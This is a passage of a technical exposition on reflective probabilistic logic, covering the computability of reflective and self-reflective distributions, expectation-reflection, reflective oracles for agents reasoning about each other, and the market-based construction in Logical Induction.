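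This distribution is limit-computable, meaning that a program without an oracle can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to each value. At stage s, the program runs the search for s steps and follows the cutting procedure as if every box not yet refuted contained a reflective distribution. A guess changes only when the search refutes another box. The first n cuts have 2ⁿ possible outcomes, and the program moves through these in a fixed order without going back, so its guess about them changes at most 2ⁿ − 1 times. For example, if the first two cuts both concern φ₁, they determine ℙ(φ₁) to within ¼ after at most three changes. But no program can determine in general when the last change has happened.

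Jockusch and Soare showed in *Degrees of Members of Π⁰₁ Classes* that every non-empty Π⁰₁ class of sets has a member that is computationally equivalent to a set that some program can list. The sequence of lower and upper halves in our construction is such a member. They also showed that for some classes, every such member is as hard to compute as the halting problem. That is the case here, because any listable set that computes a completion of Peano arithmetic also solves the halting problem.

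Other reflective distributions are easier to compute than this one. By the low basis theorem, which Jockusch and Soare published in 1972, every non-empty Π⁰₁ class has a low member. A sequence is low if the halting problem for programs that use it as an oracle is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. A low sequence is limit-computable, but no program can solve the ordinary halting problem by using it as an oracle.

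To prove the theorem, we start with the set of all sequences of halves that lead to reflective distributions. We ask whether the first program runs forever with any of these sequences as its oracle. The sequences for which it runs forever form an effectively closed set, because a program that halts has read only finitely many terms of its oracle. A halting oracle can therefore decide whether any such sequences exist. If they do, we keep only those. If not, the program halts with every sequence in the set, and we keep them all. We repeat this on the remaining sequences for the second program, the third, and so on. By compactness, at least one sequence survives every step. The halting oracle's answers determine, for every program, whether it halts with this sequence as its oracle, so the sequence is low.

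Some reflective distribution is therefore limit-computable and cannot be used to solve the halting problem. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* gives a harder construction of a limit-computable distribution that is reflective about its own defining formula.

### Reflection costs no more computation than coherence

Any completion of Peano arithmetic is enough to compute a reflective distribution, even one that contains false statements about the ordinary whole numbers. Let C be such a completion. We cut boxes as before, but now we have to choose between the two halves without a halting oracle. Let R be the sentence

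"the search refutes the lower half at some stage by which it has not refuted the upper half."

R is a statement about what a program does, so it is a sentence of arithmetic, and C contains either R or ¬R. We keep the upper half if C contains R and the lower half if C contains ¬R.

Suppose the box we are cutting contains a reflective distribution. There are three possibilities:

- If only the upper half contains one, the search refutes the lower half at some stage and never refutes the upper half. Peano arithmetic can verify the steps up to that stage, so it proves R. C therefore contains R, and we keep the upper half.
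- If only the lower half contains one, the search refutes the upper half at a stage when it has not refuted the lower half. Peano arithmetic can verify this too. It follows that any later refutation of the lower half would come too late to make R true, so Peano arithmetic proves ¬R, and we keep the lower half.
- If both halves contain one, either choice is correct.

So we always keep a half that contains a reflective distribution, even though C may be wrong about R in the third case. The boxes again shrink to a reflective distribution.

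If T contains Peano arithmetic, an oracle for any coherent distribution over T lets us compute a completion of T, which includes a completion of Peano arithmetic. By the argument just given, that completion lets us compute a reflective distribution over T. The oracles that compute a coherent distribution are therefore exactly the ones that compute a reflective distribution. The reflective distribution can disagree with the original coherent one about sentences of L.

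The same method finds an infinite path through any infinite binary tree whose membership a program can decide. We replace the boxes with the finite sequences in the tree and ask C which of the two extensions turns out to be a dead end first. For this reason, *Low upper bounds of ideals* (2007) describes a closely related Π⁰₁ class as "universal". So if a reflective distribution over Peano arithmetic exists, Kleene's tree must have an infinite path. Therefore, no proof of the 2013 theorem could be fully constructive.

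*The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016) lists two more results by Jockusch and Soare that hold for every non-empty Π⁰₁ class. The first implies that for any non-computable set X, there is a reflective distribution from which X cannot be computed. So although every reflective distribution contains non-computable information, no single non-computable set can be computed from all of them. The second implies that there is a reflective distribution such that every function computable from it is bounded by some computable function. Such a distribution is never limit-computable, so it is not one of the low distributions.

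## A distribution that is reflective about its own definition

The reader who noticed the missing prime in the 2013 draft also complained that the theorem gives no formula of L that defines ℙ. P is just a symbol, connected to ℙ only by the interval sentences to which ℙ gives probability 1. In the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the reader granted that a definition might be too much to ask for, but thought the reflection condition would "lack teeth" without one.

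Christiano later asked whether a formula of L can define a distribution that is reflective about that very formula. Let D be the function that the formula defines. Then a < D('φ') < b is a sentence of L, so we no longer need the symbol P, and ℙ only has to assign probabilities to the sentences of L. We call ℙ self-reflective if it is coherent, if D(‘φ’) is in fact ℙ(φ) for every φ, and if

a < ℙ(φ) < b implies ℙ(a < D('φ') < b) = 1

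for every sentence φ of L and all rationals a and b. The second requirement concerns the ordinary whole numbers. In other models of T, the same formula may define a different function.

In 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat proved that self-reflective distributions exist.

### Definable distributions that are wrong about themselves

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that a coherent distribution over Peano arithmetic that satisfies Gaifman's condition must give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. Their proof adds quantifiers step by step. If "F(x) for some x" is true, then some instance F(n) is true and already has probability 1, so the sentence does too. If the sentence is false, every instance has probability 0, and by Gaifman's condition so does the sentence. By Tarski's theorem, no formula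 of arithmetic can define which sentences of arithmetic are true, so none can define such a distribution.

Definable distributions exist if we don't require Gaifman's condition. Mercier and colleagues use the logician Solomon Feferman's 1960 observation that arithmetic can define a completion of Peano arithmetic. To construct one, we go through the sentences in order and keep each one that is consistent with Peano arithmetic and the sentences kept so far. A formula can describe this procedure, and therefore the distribution concentrated on the resulting completion C. Finite mixtures of such distributions are also definable.

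However, the distribution concentrated on C is wrong about itself. Let D be its definition and use the diagonal lemma to get

G ⇔ D('G') < 0.5.

If C contains G, then D('G') is 1, but C contains the statement that it is below 0.5. If C contains ¬G, then D('G') is 0, but C contains the statement that it is at least 0.5. The finite mixtures fail too, because the splitting argument that ruled out countable mixtures for P also works for D.

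### Why the fixed-point argument fails for most formulas

Given a formula that defines a function D, let R_D(ℙ) be the set of all sentences a < D('φ') < b for which a < ℙ(φ) < b. Let f_D(ℙ) be the set of coherent distributions that give every sentence in R_D(ℙ) probability 1. f_D depends on how the formula is written, because that determines which sentences belong to R_D(ℙ), but not on the values of D. The formula can therefore refer to f_D without circularity, since the diagonal lemma allows a formula to refer to its own code number.

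As before, the sets f_D(ℙ) are convex and the graph is closed, but the sets may be empty. The original proof relied on our freedom to choose the values of P, whereas T may prove facts about D. For example, if the formula defines the constant function ½, T proves D('0 = 0') = ½, and f_D(ℙ) is empty for every ℙ, just as f(ℙ) was when T had an axiom putting P('0 = 0') below 0.5. With Feferman's completion, T can prove that D takes only the values 0 and 1, so f_D(ℙ) is empty if, for instance, ℙ(φ) = 0.3.

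We therefore need a formula for which T cannot rule out any finite set of values. The formula must also define a fixed point of its own f_D.

### The search step

A finite specification assigns rational values between 0 and 1 to finitely many sentences, one value to each. For example:

D('0 = 0') = 0.2 and D('0 = 1') = 0.9.

The values need not be coherent. A specification is itself a sentence of L, so T might refute it.

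In *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat define D in two steps:

1. Search through all proofs in T for one that refutes a finite specification. If there is one, take the first, give D the values in the specification it refutes, and let D be 0 everywhere else.
2. If there is no such proof, let D be the least fixed point of f_D.

As in the last section, we find the least fixed point by minimising one coordinate after another, which works as long as f_D has a fixed point.

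If T is consistent, the first step never finds a proof. Suppose it did, and let σ be the specification that the first such proof refutes. By definition, D has the values in σ. Only finitely many proofs come before this one, so T proves that it is the first, and therefore proves σ. But T also refutes σ, so T is inconsistent.

A consistent T cannot prove that D('0 = 0') is not 0.2, even though logical truths have probability 1. If the first proof found were a proof of that statement, D('0 = 0') would be 0.2, and T could prove this too, so T would be inconsistent.

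It follows that f_D(ℙ) is never empty. As in the original proof, suitable rational values at finitely many sentences satisfy any finite part of R_D(ℙ). These values form a specification, which T does not refute, so by compactness T is consistent with all of R_D(ℙ). By the Fan-Glicksberg theorem, f_D then has a fixed point. The search in the first step finds nothing, so D is the least fixed point, and the distribution is self-reflective.

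The post compares the search to the "chicken step" in decision theory, where a program chooses between actions by proving what would follow from each. The program first searches for a proof that it will not take a certain action, and takes that action if it finds one. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove in advance that the program will avoid any particular action.

The same device produces sentences that are independent of one another. The sentences are defined so that if T refutes any finite pattern of truth values for them, their actual truth values match the first pattern it refutes. By the argument above, a consistent T refutes no pattern. In a 2018 comment on the post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, Eisenstat recommended repairing the post with such sentences. It had used consistency statements, which are not independent. For example, if Peano arithmetic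 together with the statement of its own consistency is consistent, then so is Peano arithmetic alone.

### A limit-computable version

The least fixed point is hard to define because its definition refers to the set of all fixed points. The language of set theory can express this definition, but the language of arithmetic can refer only to numbers. In their second construction, Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat keep the search and replace the least fixed point with one that a program can compute using a halting oracle. The oracle also determines whether the search ever stops, which settles the first step.

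For the second step, let U be a theory with a new function symbol p. Its axioms are basic facts about numbers, the rules of coherence for p, and every sentence of the form

if a < p('φ') < b, then p('a < D('φ') < b') = 1.

The post uses set theory as the background for U, though much simpler axioms are enough. The symbol p is only a tool for computing ℙ, and ℙ assigns no probabilities to sentences that contain p. Since f_D has a fixed point, we can interpret p as that fixed point and make every axiom of U true, so U is consistent.

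With a halting oracle, a program can list a completion C of U by keeping each sentence that is consistent with U and the sentences already kept. To compute the probability of φ to within ε, the program lists C until it reaches a sentence of the form a < p('φ') < b with b − a < ε, then returns a. Such a sentence always appears, because finitely many overlapping intervals of length below ε cover the range from 0 to 1, and C must contain a sentence placing p('φ') in at least one of them.

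In the limit, this gives the standard part of p('φ'), the only real number that lies between a and b, inclusive, whenever C contains a < p('φ') < b. Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat credit this step to Fallenstein. We need it because C may contain 0 < p('φ') < 1/n for every n. No real number satisfies all these inequalities, but the standard part is 0.

Let ℙ(φ) be the standard part of p('φ'). ℙ satisfies the splitting rule because p does. The two sides of the equation for ℙ can differ only by an infinitesimal, and both are real numbers, so they are equal. The other rules carry over in the same way.

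To show that ℙ is self-reflective, suppose a < ℙ(φ) < b. C contains interval sentences about p('φ') that are narrow enough to fit between a and b, so C also contains a < p('φ') < b. By the axioms of U, C contains p('a < D('φ') < b') = 1, so ℙ gives a < D('φ') < b probability 1. The formula for D describes exactly this computation, so ℙ is self-reflective.

The fixed points of f_D form an effectively closed set, so the box-cutting procedure from the last section would also work in the second step.

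### How close this is to optimal

No coherent distribution is computable, so limit-computability is roughly the best we can hope for. Mercier and colleagues also rule out distributions that a program can approximate only from below or only from above, but their proof has a gap. It shows that we could compute a completion from such a distribution, which is not a contradiction. A program can list the programs that halt, and knowing exactly which programs halt also lets us compute a completion. The last section's argument about ℙ(¬φ) avoids the gap.

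But the full halting oracle is not necessary. According to the 2015 post, any definable completion of U lets us compute a distribution that is reflective about the version of D that uses that completion. By the low basis theorem, U has a completion that is limit-computable but does not solve the halting problem, so some self-reflective distribution does not solve it either.

Mercier and colleagues think that limit-computable probabilities have no practical use. A program's guesses converge to ℙ(φ), but the program never gives a bound on their error or even shows whether they are too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about limits, but they usually know how fast their estimates converge.

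### False sentences with probability 1

Every self-reflective distribution gives probability 1 to some false sentence of L. Take

G ⇔ D('G') < 1.

The earlier argument shows that ℙ(G) = 1. Since D('G') is in fact ℙ(G), it is 1, and G is false.

The symbol P avoids this problem. For any coherent distribution over L there is a reflective distribution that agrees with it on L, so a reflective distribution can be right about every sentence of arithmetic and wrong only about P. In the 2013 discussion, Fallenstein suggested that we think of the real world as one of the non-standard models, where the true value of P('φ') differs from ℙ(φ) by an infinitesimal. We cannot reinterpret D this way, because D is a formula of arithmetic and already has a meaning over the ordinary whole numbers.

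The liar sentence G with threshold 0.3 also becomes an ordinary sentence of arithmetic when D replaces P. It still has probability 0.3, so D('G') = 0.3 and G is false. T can neither prove nor refute G, because T cannot rule out any value of D('G').

### The consistency of T

The search step makes the distribution wrong about T as well. Suppose T is strong enough to carry out the existence proof, as Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat expected Peano arithmetic to be. Then T proves

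if T is consistent, then D is coherent and self-reflective.

The argument in *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that ℙ must give the second half of this sentence probability 0. ℙ therefore gives probability 1 to the claim that T is inconsistent, even though the construction works only because T is consistent.

An inconsistent theory proves everything, so almost every completion contains the statement that the search succeeded. In a model of such a completion, the proof that the search finds has a non-standard length, and D takes its values from the specification that this proof refutes. For every ordinary sentence φ, D('φ') differs from ℙ(φ) by at most an infinitesimal, as reflection requires. But D is 0 everywhere outside the specification, which is finite according to the model. ℙ therefore gives probability 1 to the statement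 that D is positive for only finitely many sentences. This statement is false, because D is actually 1 for all of the infinitely many logical truths. For each particular logical truth φ, ℙ also gives probability 1 to D('φ') > 0.99.

We can change which consistency statement gets probability 0 by adding an axiom. Let T⁺ be T plus the axiom that T is consistent, and suppose T⁺ is consistent. If we apply the construction to T⁺, the resulting distribution gives probability 1 to the consistency of T, which is now an axiom, but probability 0 to the consistency of T⁺.

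### Whether it matters that T proves so little

Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat wanted a definable distribution so that T could reason about it in concrete terms, but they acknowledged that their construction largely defeats this purpose. T can prove general statements about D, such as the conditional above, but it cannot rule out any combination of values for finitely many sentences. They suggested exempting some behaviours from the search so that T could prove more about D. The sets f_D(ℙ) might then be empty for some ℙ, and the fixed-point argument would have to work around this.

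Christiano replied that he did not think we should care whether T proves useful facts about the distribution. He argued that we can condition the distribution on explicit observations of its own values, as long as it is not dogmatic about falsehoods concerning itself. He added that he might share the concern after more thought.

This distribution does not fully meet his proviso, because it gives probability 1 to the false statement that D is positive for only finitely many sentences. Conditioning on an event of positive probability cannot change that probability. The reply is more convincing for statements about particular values, because the distribution already gives probability 1 to every true open-interval statement about them.

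Christiano thought the important next step was to find a distribution that is reflective and also gives positive probability to its own reflection principle, which would require a weaker principle. A related question of his, listed in the post, is which bad beliefs coherence and reflection rule out. Two other questions in the post are whether a definable reflective distribution can be coherent over a theory that proves useful facts about it, and whether some weaker kind of reflection is computable.

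*Logical Induction* gives a positive answer to the last question. Its algorithm is computable, and the probabilities it assigns to statements about its own current probabilities become accurate over time. The limit of the algorithm's probabilities is limit-computable but need not be reflective about its own definition. Suppose we run the algorithm on Peano arithmetic and let D be the limit, with the convention that D is 0 everywhere if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic proves that D('0 = 0') > 0.5 if and only if Peano arithmetic is consistent. D assigns a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to every sentence that Peano arithmetic leaves undecided, including the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It therefore assigns D('0 = 0') > 0.5 a probability below 1, although D('0 = 0') is 1.

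*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) achieves a similar kind of self-knowledge for agents that choose actions. It constructs an agent that predicts its own behaviour and has consistent beliefs about its own policy, the rule by which it acts. The construction is limit-computable and uses oracles that answer questions about programs with access to the same oracle.

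## The same method applied to expectations and to oracles

The argument behind the 2013 theorem works for any reflection condition whose corresponding map meets the hypotheses of Kakutani's theorem. A natural condition to change is the one that forces a reflective distribution to give probability 0 to the claim that P is both coherent and reflective. Christiano asked whether a condition about average values would allow a distribution to believe in its own reflectivity, and a proof from December 2015 shows that it does.

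### Reflection on average

The proof is about bounded quantities, which are formulas that T proves to hold of exactly one real number, lying between two rational bounds. For example, the indicator of any sentence φ is a bounded quantity that is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false.

A bounded quantity X has a value, up to an infinitesimal, in each completion of T. If we draw the completion at random, as in the definition of coherence, X has an average value 𝔼[X]. This average lies within any bounds that T proves for X, and 𝔼[X + Y] = 𝔼[X] + 𝔼[Y]. Conversely, every function 𝔼 with these two properties comes from exactly one coherent distribution, whose probability for φ is 𝔼 of φ's indicator. We call such functions expectations and write 𝔼(φ) for that probability. The space of expectations is the space of coherent distributions in another notation, so it is also non-empty, convex and compact.

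The language now contains a symbol E for the expectation instead of P. The new condition is that for every bounded quantity X,

𝔼[E['X']] = 𝔼[X].

An 𝔼 that satisfies this condition is expectation-reflective. Full reflection implies the condition, because E['X'] then differs from 𝔼[X] by at most an infinitesimal in almost every completion. The condition is weaker than full reflection because errors can cancel. For example, if 𝔼[X] = 0.5, 𝔼 may assign equal probability to E['X'] being 0.2 and to it being 0.8.

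Both sides of the equation are linear in 𝔼, so a mixture of expectation-reflective expectations is expectation-reflective. Mixing doesn't always preserve full reflection. For example, our earlier equal mixture of two reflective distributions, which give φ probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, is not reflective. But its average estimate of P('φ') is 0.5, which is all that the new condition requires.

The liar sentence shows that the new condition is weaker than full reflection. Let G ⇔ E('G') < 0.3, where E('G') is short for E applied to G's indicator. Full reflection forces G to have probability 0.3. The new condition also allows 0.5, if E('G') is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. G is true in the first case and false in the second, so its probability is 0.5, which matches the average of 0.2 and 0.8.

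### Why belief in reflectivity becomes possible

Let refl be the sentence stating that E['E['X']'] = E['X'] for every X on which E is defined. We want an expectation-reflective 𝔼 with 𝔼(refl) = 1.

The earlier impossibility proof used the liar sentence with threshold 1, which is now G ⇔ E('G') < 1. Suppose that E is coherent and E('G') = 0.9. Under full reflection, E would have to assign probability 1 to E('G') < 1, and therefore to G, which contradicts E('G') = 0.9. The sentence refl requires only that the expected value of E('G') under E be 0.9. E can meet this requirement by assigning probability 0.9 to the value 8/9 and probability 0.1 to the value 1. The expected value is then 0.9 × 8/9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.9, and G, which is true only in the first case, has probability 0.9.

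To prove that a suitable 𝔼 exists, we again send each expectation to the expectations that describe it. We could start by sending 𝔼 to every 𝔻 with 𝔻[E['X']] = 𝔼[X] for all X. Kakutani's theorem then yields an expectation-reflective 𝔼, but nothing makes it believe refl. We can't repair this by also requiring 𝔻(refl) = 1, because then

𝔼[X] = 𝔻[E['X']] = 𝔻[E['E['X']']] = 𝔼[E['X']].

Only an 𝔼 that was already expectation-reflective would have a description, and the other sets would be empty.

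The 2015 proof therefore requires more confidence in refl the closer 𝔼 is to being reflective. Let d be the distance from 𝔼 to the nearest expectation-reflective expectation. As with distributions, the distance is a weighted sum of differences, with weight 2⁻ⁿ for the nth quantity. Here we also divide each difference by b − a, the width of the range that T proves for the quantity, so d is never above 1. A description 𝔻 of 𝔼 has to satisfy

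- 𝔻[E['X']] = 𝔼[X] for every bounded quantity X, and
- 𝔻(refl) ≥ 1 − d.

If 𝔼 describes itself, the equation makes it expectation-reflective. Then d = 0, and the inequality gives 𝔼(refl) = 1.

The sets of descriptions are convex, because d depends only on 𝔼 and mixing descriptions of the same 𝔼 preserves both requirements. The graph is closed because d varies continuously with 𝔼 and the inequality is not strict. The difficult part is again showing that every 𝔼 has a description.

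### The counterbalancing mixture

Let ℍ be the expectation-reflective expectation nearest to 𝔼. We first look for a description of ℍ. We interpret E as ℍ in the ordinary universe of sets, and let ℍ* be the expectation that gives every bounded quantity its actual value there. Then ℍ*[E['X']] = ℍ[X]. Since ℍ is expectation-reflective, refl is true in this interpretation, so ℍ*(refl) = 1. If 𝔼 = ℍ, then ℍ* is the description we need.

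If 𝔼 differs from ℍ, then ℍ* believes refl but is wrong about 𝔼. We correct it by mixing in a second expectation 𝕁*, which we get by interpreting E as some other function 𝕁:

𝔻 = (1 − d) ℍ* + d 𝕁*.

The first term already gives refl a probability of at least 1 − d. The average estimates are correct if (1 − d) ℍ[X] + d 𝕁[X] = 𝔼[X] for every X, so we solve for 𝕁:

𝕁[X] = ℍ[X] + (𝔼[X] − ℍ[X]) / d.

For example, let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 with 𝔼[X] = 0.5 and ℍ[X] = 0.4, and let d = 0.05. Then 𝕁[X] = 0.4 + 0.1/0.05 = 2.4. The mixture has the right average, since 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 2.4 = 0.5. But an expectation cannot assign 2.4 to a quantity that T proves is at most 1.

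The proof therefore also uses pseudo-expectations. These satisfy the same addition rule but may assign the nth quantity, X, a value up to 2ⁿ(b − a) outside its range on either side. The function 𝕁 stays within this limit. X contributes |𝔼[X] − ℍ[X]| / (2ⁿ(b − a)) to the distance d, so dividing |𝔼[X] − ℍ[X]| by d gives at most 2ⁿ(b − a).

T must be compatible with every pseudo-expectation, but it must also prove some bounds on E['X'], or E['X'] would not be a bounded quantity. We therefore build T in stages. The first stage is set theory with the statement that E obeys the addition rule wherever E is defined. Each later stage adds the axiom that if the previous stage proves that X lies between a and b, then E['X'] exists and lies in the wider range allowed to pseudo-expectations. T is the union of all the stages. Unlike the axioms of the original theorem, its axioms mention E, but they are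 true in the ordinary universe of sets whichever pseudo-expectation E denotes.

The same proof gives a fixed point that is certain of any other statement true of all expectation-reflective expectations. One such statement is that E is a genuine expectation, or equivalently that it is coherent. So 𝔼 can be certain that E is both coherent and reflective.

The author presented the proof as not yet vetted and thanked Sam Eisenstat for pointing out a significant gap in an earlier version. The steps given here are correct if set theory has a standard model. The author left open whether such an expectation can also be reflective about its own definition. It was also unclear how many quantities the result covers. The theorem does not apply to a quantity unless T can prove a bound on it. T may be unable to do this for a quantity that depends on all the values of E and could be enormous if E were only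 a pseudo-expectation.

### What the belief adds

Belief in E's coherence and reflectivity restores some of what was lost under the weaker condition. Take G ⇔ E('G') < 0.3 again, and let p = 𝔼(G), where 𝔼 is expectation-reflective and assigns probability 1 to E being coherent and reflective. By coherence, E('G') lies between 0 and 1. It is below 0.3 with probability p and at least 0.3 otherwise, so its average is at least 0.3(1 − p) and at most 0.3p + (1 − p). This average equals p because 𝔼 is expectation-reflective, so p lies between 3/13 and 10/17, or about 0.231 and 0.588.

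Since 𝔼 is certain that E is coherent and reflective, its average estimate of E's probability for this statement is 1. A coherent E gives no sentence a probability above 1, so in almost every completion E's probability for the statement is 1 or infinitesimally less. The argument about p therefore also holds for E('G'), up to an infinitesimal, so we can replace the bounds of 0 and 1 on E('G') with 0.231 and 0.588. In general, if E('G') lies between l and u, then p lies between 0.3/(1.3 − l) and u/(0.7 + u).

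| Times applied | Lower bound on p | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.588 |
| 2 | 0.281 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 0.294 | 0.395 |

Both bounds converge to 0.3, so p = 0.3, as under full reflection.

Truth-tellers still behave differently. Let G ⇔ E('G') > ½. As we did for P, we can restrict the proof to expectations with 𝔼(G) = 0 or to those with 𝔼(G) = 1. Each restriction gives an expectation-reflective 𝔼 that is certain of refl. The equal mixture of the two is also expectation-reflective and certain of refl. It gives G probability ½ because it is evenly divided between E('G') = 0 and E('G') = 1. Full reflection rules out this division.

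### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation can run forever, each simulating the other. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this by giving both programs access to an oracle that answers questions about programs that use it. Their programs are probabilistic machines, which can flip coins with any rational bias as well as call the oracle. A query consists of a machine M, which must halt with probability 1 and return 0 or 1, and a rational number p. An oracle is reflective if

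- it answers 1 whenever M returns 1 with probability above p, and
- it answers 0 whenever M returns 1 with probability below p.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities. Its answers to different calls are independent, even when the query is the same.

Suppose we try to defeat the oracle with a machine that queries it about itself and returns the opposite of the answer. Let M query the oracle about M with p = 0.3, and return 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 0.3, the oracle would always answer 1, and M would never return 1. If 1 − q were below 0.3, the oracle would always answer 0, and M would always return 1. Both cases are contradictions, so 1 − q = 0.3 and the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7. The liar sentence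 with threshold 0.3 and its negation likewise have probabilities 0.3 and 0.7.

To prove that reflective oracles exist, Fallenstein and colleagues use a space whose points are pairs of functions, query and eval. For each machine M and each p, query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1, and eval(M) is the probability that M returns 1. The table compares this proof with the one for sentences.

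| | Sentences | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Point | a coherent distribution ℙ | a pair (query, eval) |
| Requirement | if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℚ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1 | query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) > p, and 0 if eval(M) < p |
| Sets are non-empty | T is consistent with every finite part of R(ℙ) | each coordinate has a prescribed value or is free |
| Graph is closed | the inequalities for ℙ(φ) are strict | the inequalities for eval(M) are strict |
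| Fixed points | reflective distributions | reflective oracles |

The new pair (query′, eval′) also has to respect how machines work. If M halts and returns 1, then eval′(M) = 1. If M's next step is a fair coin flip leading to state N or N′, then eval′(M) is the average of eval(N) and eval(N′). And if M calls the oracle, which answers 1 with probability q, then

eval′(M) = (1 − q) eval(N) + q eval(N′),

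where N and N′ are the states after the answers 0 and 1.

These rules serve the same purpose as coherence did for sentences, but they are part of the definition of the map instead of the space. The last rule multiplies two coordinates, q and eval(N′), so restricting the space to pairs that satisfy it would make the space non-convex. In the map, the old pair fixes the right-hand side, so the rule assigns a single value to eval′(M) and does not break convexity.

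For the self-defeating machine with p = 0.3, the rules map a pair with eval(M) = x and query(M, 0.3) = q to a pair with eval′(M) = 1 − q. The new query value is 1 if x > 0.3, 0 if x < 0.3, and anything from 0 to 1 if x = 0.3. The only fixed point is x = 0.3, q = 0.7.

The proof also covers machines that might never halt. At a fixed point, eval(M) is at least the probability that M returns 1 and at most the probability that it doesn't return 0. The oracle acts as if a machine that runs forever had returned 0 or 1 with some probability, and the fixed point determines that probability.

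For a finite set of queries, game theory gives a more elementary proof. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player, possibly random, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Suppose the set contains n queries, and the machines in them make at most B oracle calls each, all to queries in the set. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose equilibria give oracles that are reflective on the set. For each query, one player chooses the oracle's answer, up to B others copy that player's probabilities to simulate independent calls, and the rest have payoffs that force the copies to be accurate. The game for the self-defeating machine has three players. Any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can be used to construct such an oracle, whereas the proof for all queries does not show how to construct one.

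### Agents that share an oracle

A reflective oracle also lets agents reason about one another. Suppose an agent has two actions, with expected payoffs u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1, and a machine returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. That probability is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent queries the oracle about the machine with p = ½ and takes the action the oracle returns. It can do this even if the payoffs depend on other agents who are querying the oracle about it. When the actions are equally good, the oracle may randomize its answer. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that the agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on their queries.

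*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses this to solve a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. Kalai and Lehrer studied players who repeat a game and update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule. They proved that the players learn to play approximately a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", which means roughly that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. For example, if players believe that all their opponents are computable, their own best responses may be uncomputable, and then their opponents' beliefs leave those responses out.

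Wyeth and colleagues consider the class of all strategies that a machine can compute with a fixed reflective oracle. The class includes every computable strategy. It also includes a mixture that gives each strategy in the class at least a fixed positive share of its probability, which a player can use as a belief about an unknown opponent, and a best response to that belief. A program that only approximates two payoffs can't detect a tie between them, but the oracle query described above gives a correct choice even when they tie.

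They prove two main results about convergence. First, in a known computable game that the players repeat forever, Bayesian players with these beliefs eventually play almost as in an approximate Nash equilibrium, with probability 1. Second, in any computable game, even if the players don't know its rules, there are limit-computable strategies for which the probability that each player is close to a best response tends to 1. These players use Thompson sampling, which means they pick a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, act optimally for it for a while, and then pick again.

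John Nachbar had proved that several natural requirements on such a class are incompatible. One is that for every random strategy in the class, there must be a deterministic one that takes only actions the random strategy takes with more than some fixed probability. The oracle's class violates this requirement because it contains a strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle about what the tth machine would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list of machines, so at some step it takes an action that this strategy takes with probability 0.

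Wyeth and colleagues use the fixed-point theorem in two places. An earlier version of the work, by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, used machines that output only 0 or 1. Wyeth and colleagues allow any finite set of symbols, so the values of eval for one machine are now a probability distribution over symbols. They check that every computation step turns distributions into distributions, then apply Kakutani's theorem as before.

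The existence theorem also shows that a search for a reflective oracle succeeds. At stage k, a program looks for a table of answer probabilities for the first k queries, all of them multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It tests each table by running the machines for at most k steps. When a table passes, the program tries to extend it to a table for stage k + 1, changing no earlier entry by more than 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. If no extension passes, it backtracks. Since a reflective oracle exists, rounding its probabilities gives a passing table for every stage, so the search never runs out of tables. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program eventually stops revising any given stage. The tables converge to a reflective oracle, which is therefore limit-computable.

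All players must use the same oracle, and different reflective oracles can answer the same query differently. Wyeth and colleagues admit that the assumption of a shared oracle is critical and hard to justify for people. They suggest that it may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### Giving up coherence at every finite stage

The limit-computable constructions give us no way to tell when an answer is final. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* is computable, so we can obtain its exact probabilities for any given day, but its probabilities are coherent only in the limit.

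The algorithm treats probabilities as market prices. A share in φ costs ℙₙ(φ) on day n and is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, given the prices. The logical induction criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. This proof also uses a fixed point, but a new one every day, and only in a finite-dimensional cube.

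Suppose a single sentence has price x, and a trader wants to buy T(x) shares, where a negative number means selling. We add T(x) to the price and limit the result to between 0 and 1. If T is continuous, Brouwer's theorem gives a price that this adjustment does not change. At that price the trader does nothing, buys at a price of 1, or sells at a price of 0, and none of these can earn a profit. For example, if T(x) = 0.8 − x, the price is 0.8.

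The argument requires trades to vary continuously with price. Suppose a trader buys one share at any price below 0.8 and sells one at any price from 0.8 up. The adjustment then sends every price below 0.8 to 1 and all the others to 0, so no price is stable. The 2013 proof needed a correspondence because of jumps like this one. *Logical Induction* can use an ordinary function because it excludes traders whose trades jump as prices change.

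A program can't always find a fixed point exactly, but it can search through rational prices until it finds some at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n, whichever sentences are true. The total gain over all days is then at most 1. The algorithm applies this search to a single trader, built so that it would make unlimited profits if any polynomial-time trader could.

For liar sentences, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence χₙ for each day n with

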